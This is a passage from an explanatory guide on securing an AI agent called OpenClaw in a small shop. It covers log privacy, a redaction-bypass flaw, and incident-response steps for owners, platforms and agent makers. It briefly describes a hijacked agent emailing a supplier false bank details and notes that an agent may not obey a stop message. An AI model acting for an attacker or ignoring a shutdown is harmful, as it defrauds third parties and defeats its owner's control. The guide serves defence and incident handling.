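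Logging creates a privacy risk because the log becomes a second copy of the customers' messages. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, saved conversations can contain passwords, file contents and links, and any program or user with access to the files can read them. The software automatically removes recognised secrets, and the owner can add her own patterns for it to match. She should also encrypt the disk and delete old records.

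Redaction can fail. OSV's *CVE-2026-62211* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw before version 2026.6.1 that let less trusted users bypass credential redaction when exporting an agent's records. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also warns that OpenClaw may send messages, files and emails to an outside model provider as part of its normal work, perhaps without the user realising. Deleting the local log doesn't delete any copies the provider has kept.

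The shop could keep full source text for 30 days and then only the account IDs, tool calls and approvals for a year. She could still find out who received an email, but might not be able to reconstruct an attack she discovers after two months. She should tell customers that an agent reads their messages and how long the shop keeps them.

### What the owner should do after an attack

Suppose a supplier calls because the shop has emailed him new bank details, and the owner knows nothing about it. Doing the right things in the wrong order can make matters worse, as solomonneas.dev's *Agent Incident Runbook* explains. People read logs while the agent is still running, or delete the only record of what happened. The owner should take these steps:

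1. Disconnect the agent by stopping its software. She shouldn't do this by sending it a message, because the model might not obey. With OpenClaw, she should also disable direct messages and remove any asterisk from the allowlists, so that the agent doesn't accept strangers' orders when it restarts.
2. Copy the logs, conversations, memory and settings before changing anything else. OpenClaw's documentation gives more than one location for saved conversations, so it is safest to copy the whole `~/.openclaw` folder. Its ordinary logs are in a temporary folder by default, which some computers empty when they restart. The copy contains passwords and should be encrypted.
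3. End all sessions and revoke the agent's tokens in the settings of each connected service, using another device. A token is a stored key that lets a program in without a password. Check Point's May bulletin describes criminals using stolen tokens to stay in Microsoft accounts despite multi-factor authentication, so a new password may not be enough.
4. Inspect sent messages, memory and allowlists. She should also look for new scheduled tasks, mail forwarding rules and payments, because an attacker may have prepared a way back in.
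5. Change every secret the agent could have exposed, including passwords and API keys it could read. If the log shows that a particular key has leaked, she should change that one immediately.
6. Warn the people who received messages and any customers whose data may have left, by phone or from an account the agent never used. If the false email asks for payment, she should call the other suppliers as soon as the agent is offline.
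7. Report the attack to the platform operator and the agent maker, and contact the bank if money has moved. In the EU, a business usually has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority after it learns of a personal data breach.

In OpenClaw's *Operator incident response*, the owner changes passwords and keys before the inspection and collects evidence last. Changing them early makes sense when an attacker may still be using them. But the owner should copy the evidence first, which takes only minutes once the agent has stopped.

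A good report to the agent maker includes the time, the software version, the attacker's message, the agent's actions, the relevant records with passwords removed, and whether other computers could reach the agent software over a network. Before reconnecting the agent, the owner should restore a clean memory, run the security audit and try the same attack on the test copy. She can then reconnect the services one at a time.

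### What the platform operator and agent maker should do

The platform operator should first suspend the affected agent's connection to its service and revoke the connection's tokens. If the same weakness affects every user of an integration, the operator may have to suspend the integration for all of them, which would leave many shops unable to answer customers. Removing only the agent's ability to start new conversations might contain the attack with less disruption.

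The platform should then preserve its own logs, including any it would normally delete after a few days. Unlike a single owner, it can use them to look for other victims by searching for agents that received the same text or link, or a message from the same account. On an encrypted service, it has to rely on accounts, times and the number of recipients.

The operator should tell the owners of those agents and the people who received false messages what happened and what to do. It should send this notice through its protected channel for security notices. The operator should also change the default setting that made the attack possible, for example by turning off link previews for bot accounts. If it only publishes advice, most existing installations will probably keep the old setting.

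OpenClaw, an agent maker, plans to disclose serious flaws in coordination with the people who reported them, check that the released software contains the fix, and then review the incident. The review covers the timeline, the cause, why nobody detected the problem sooner and how to prevent it. The maker should also add the attack to its automated tests, along with several reworded versions and the ordinary requests that most resemble it. A fix would then fail the tests if it blocked only the original wording, or if it blocked ordinary requests such as customers asking for their invoices.
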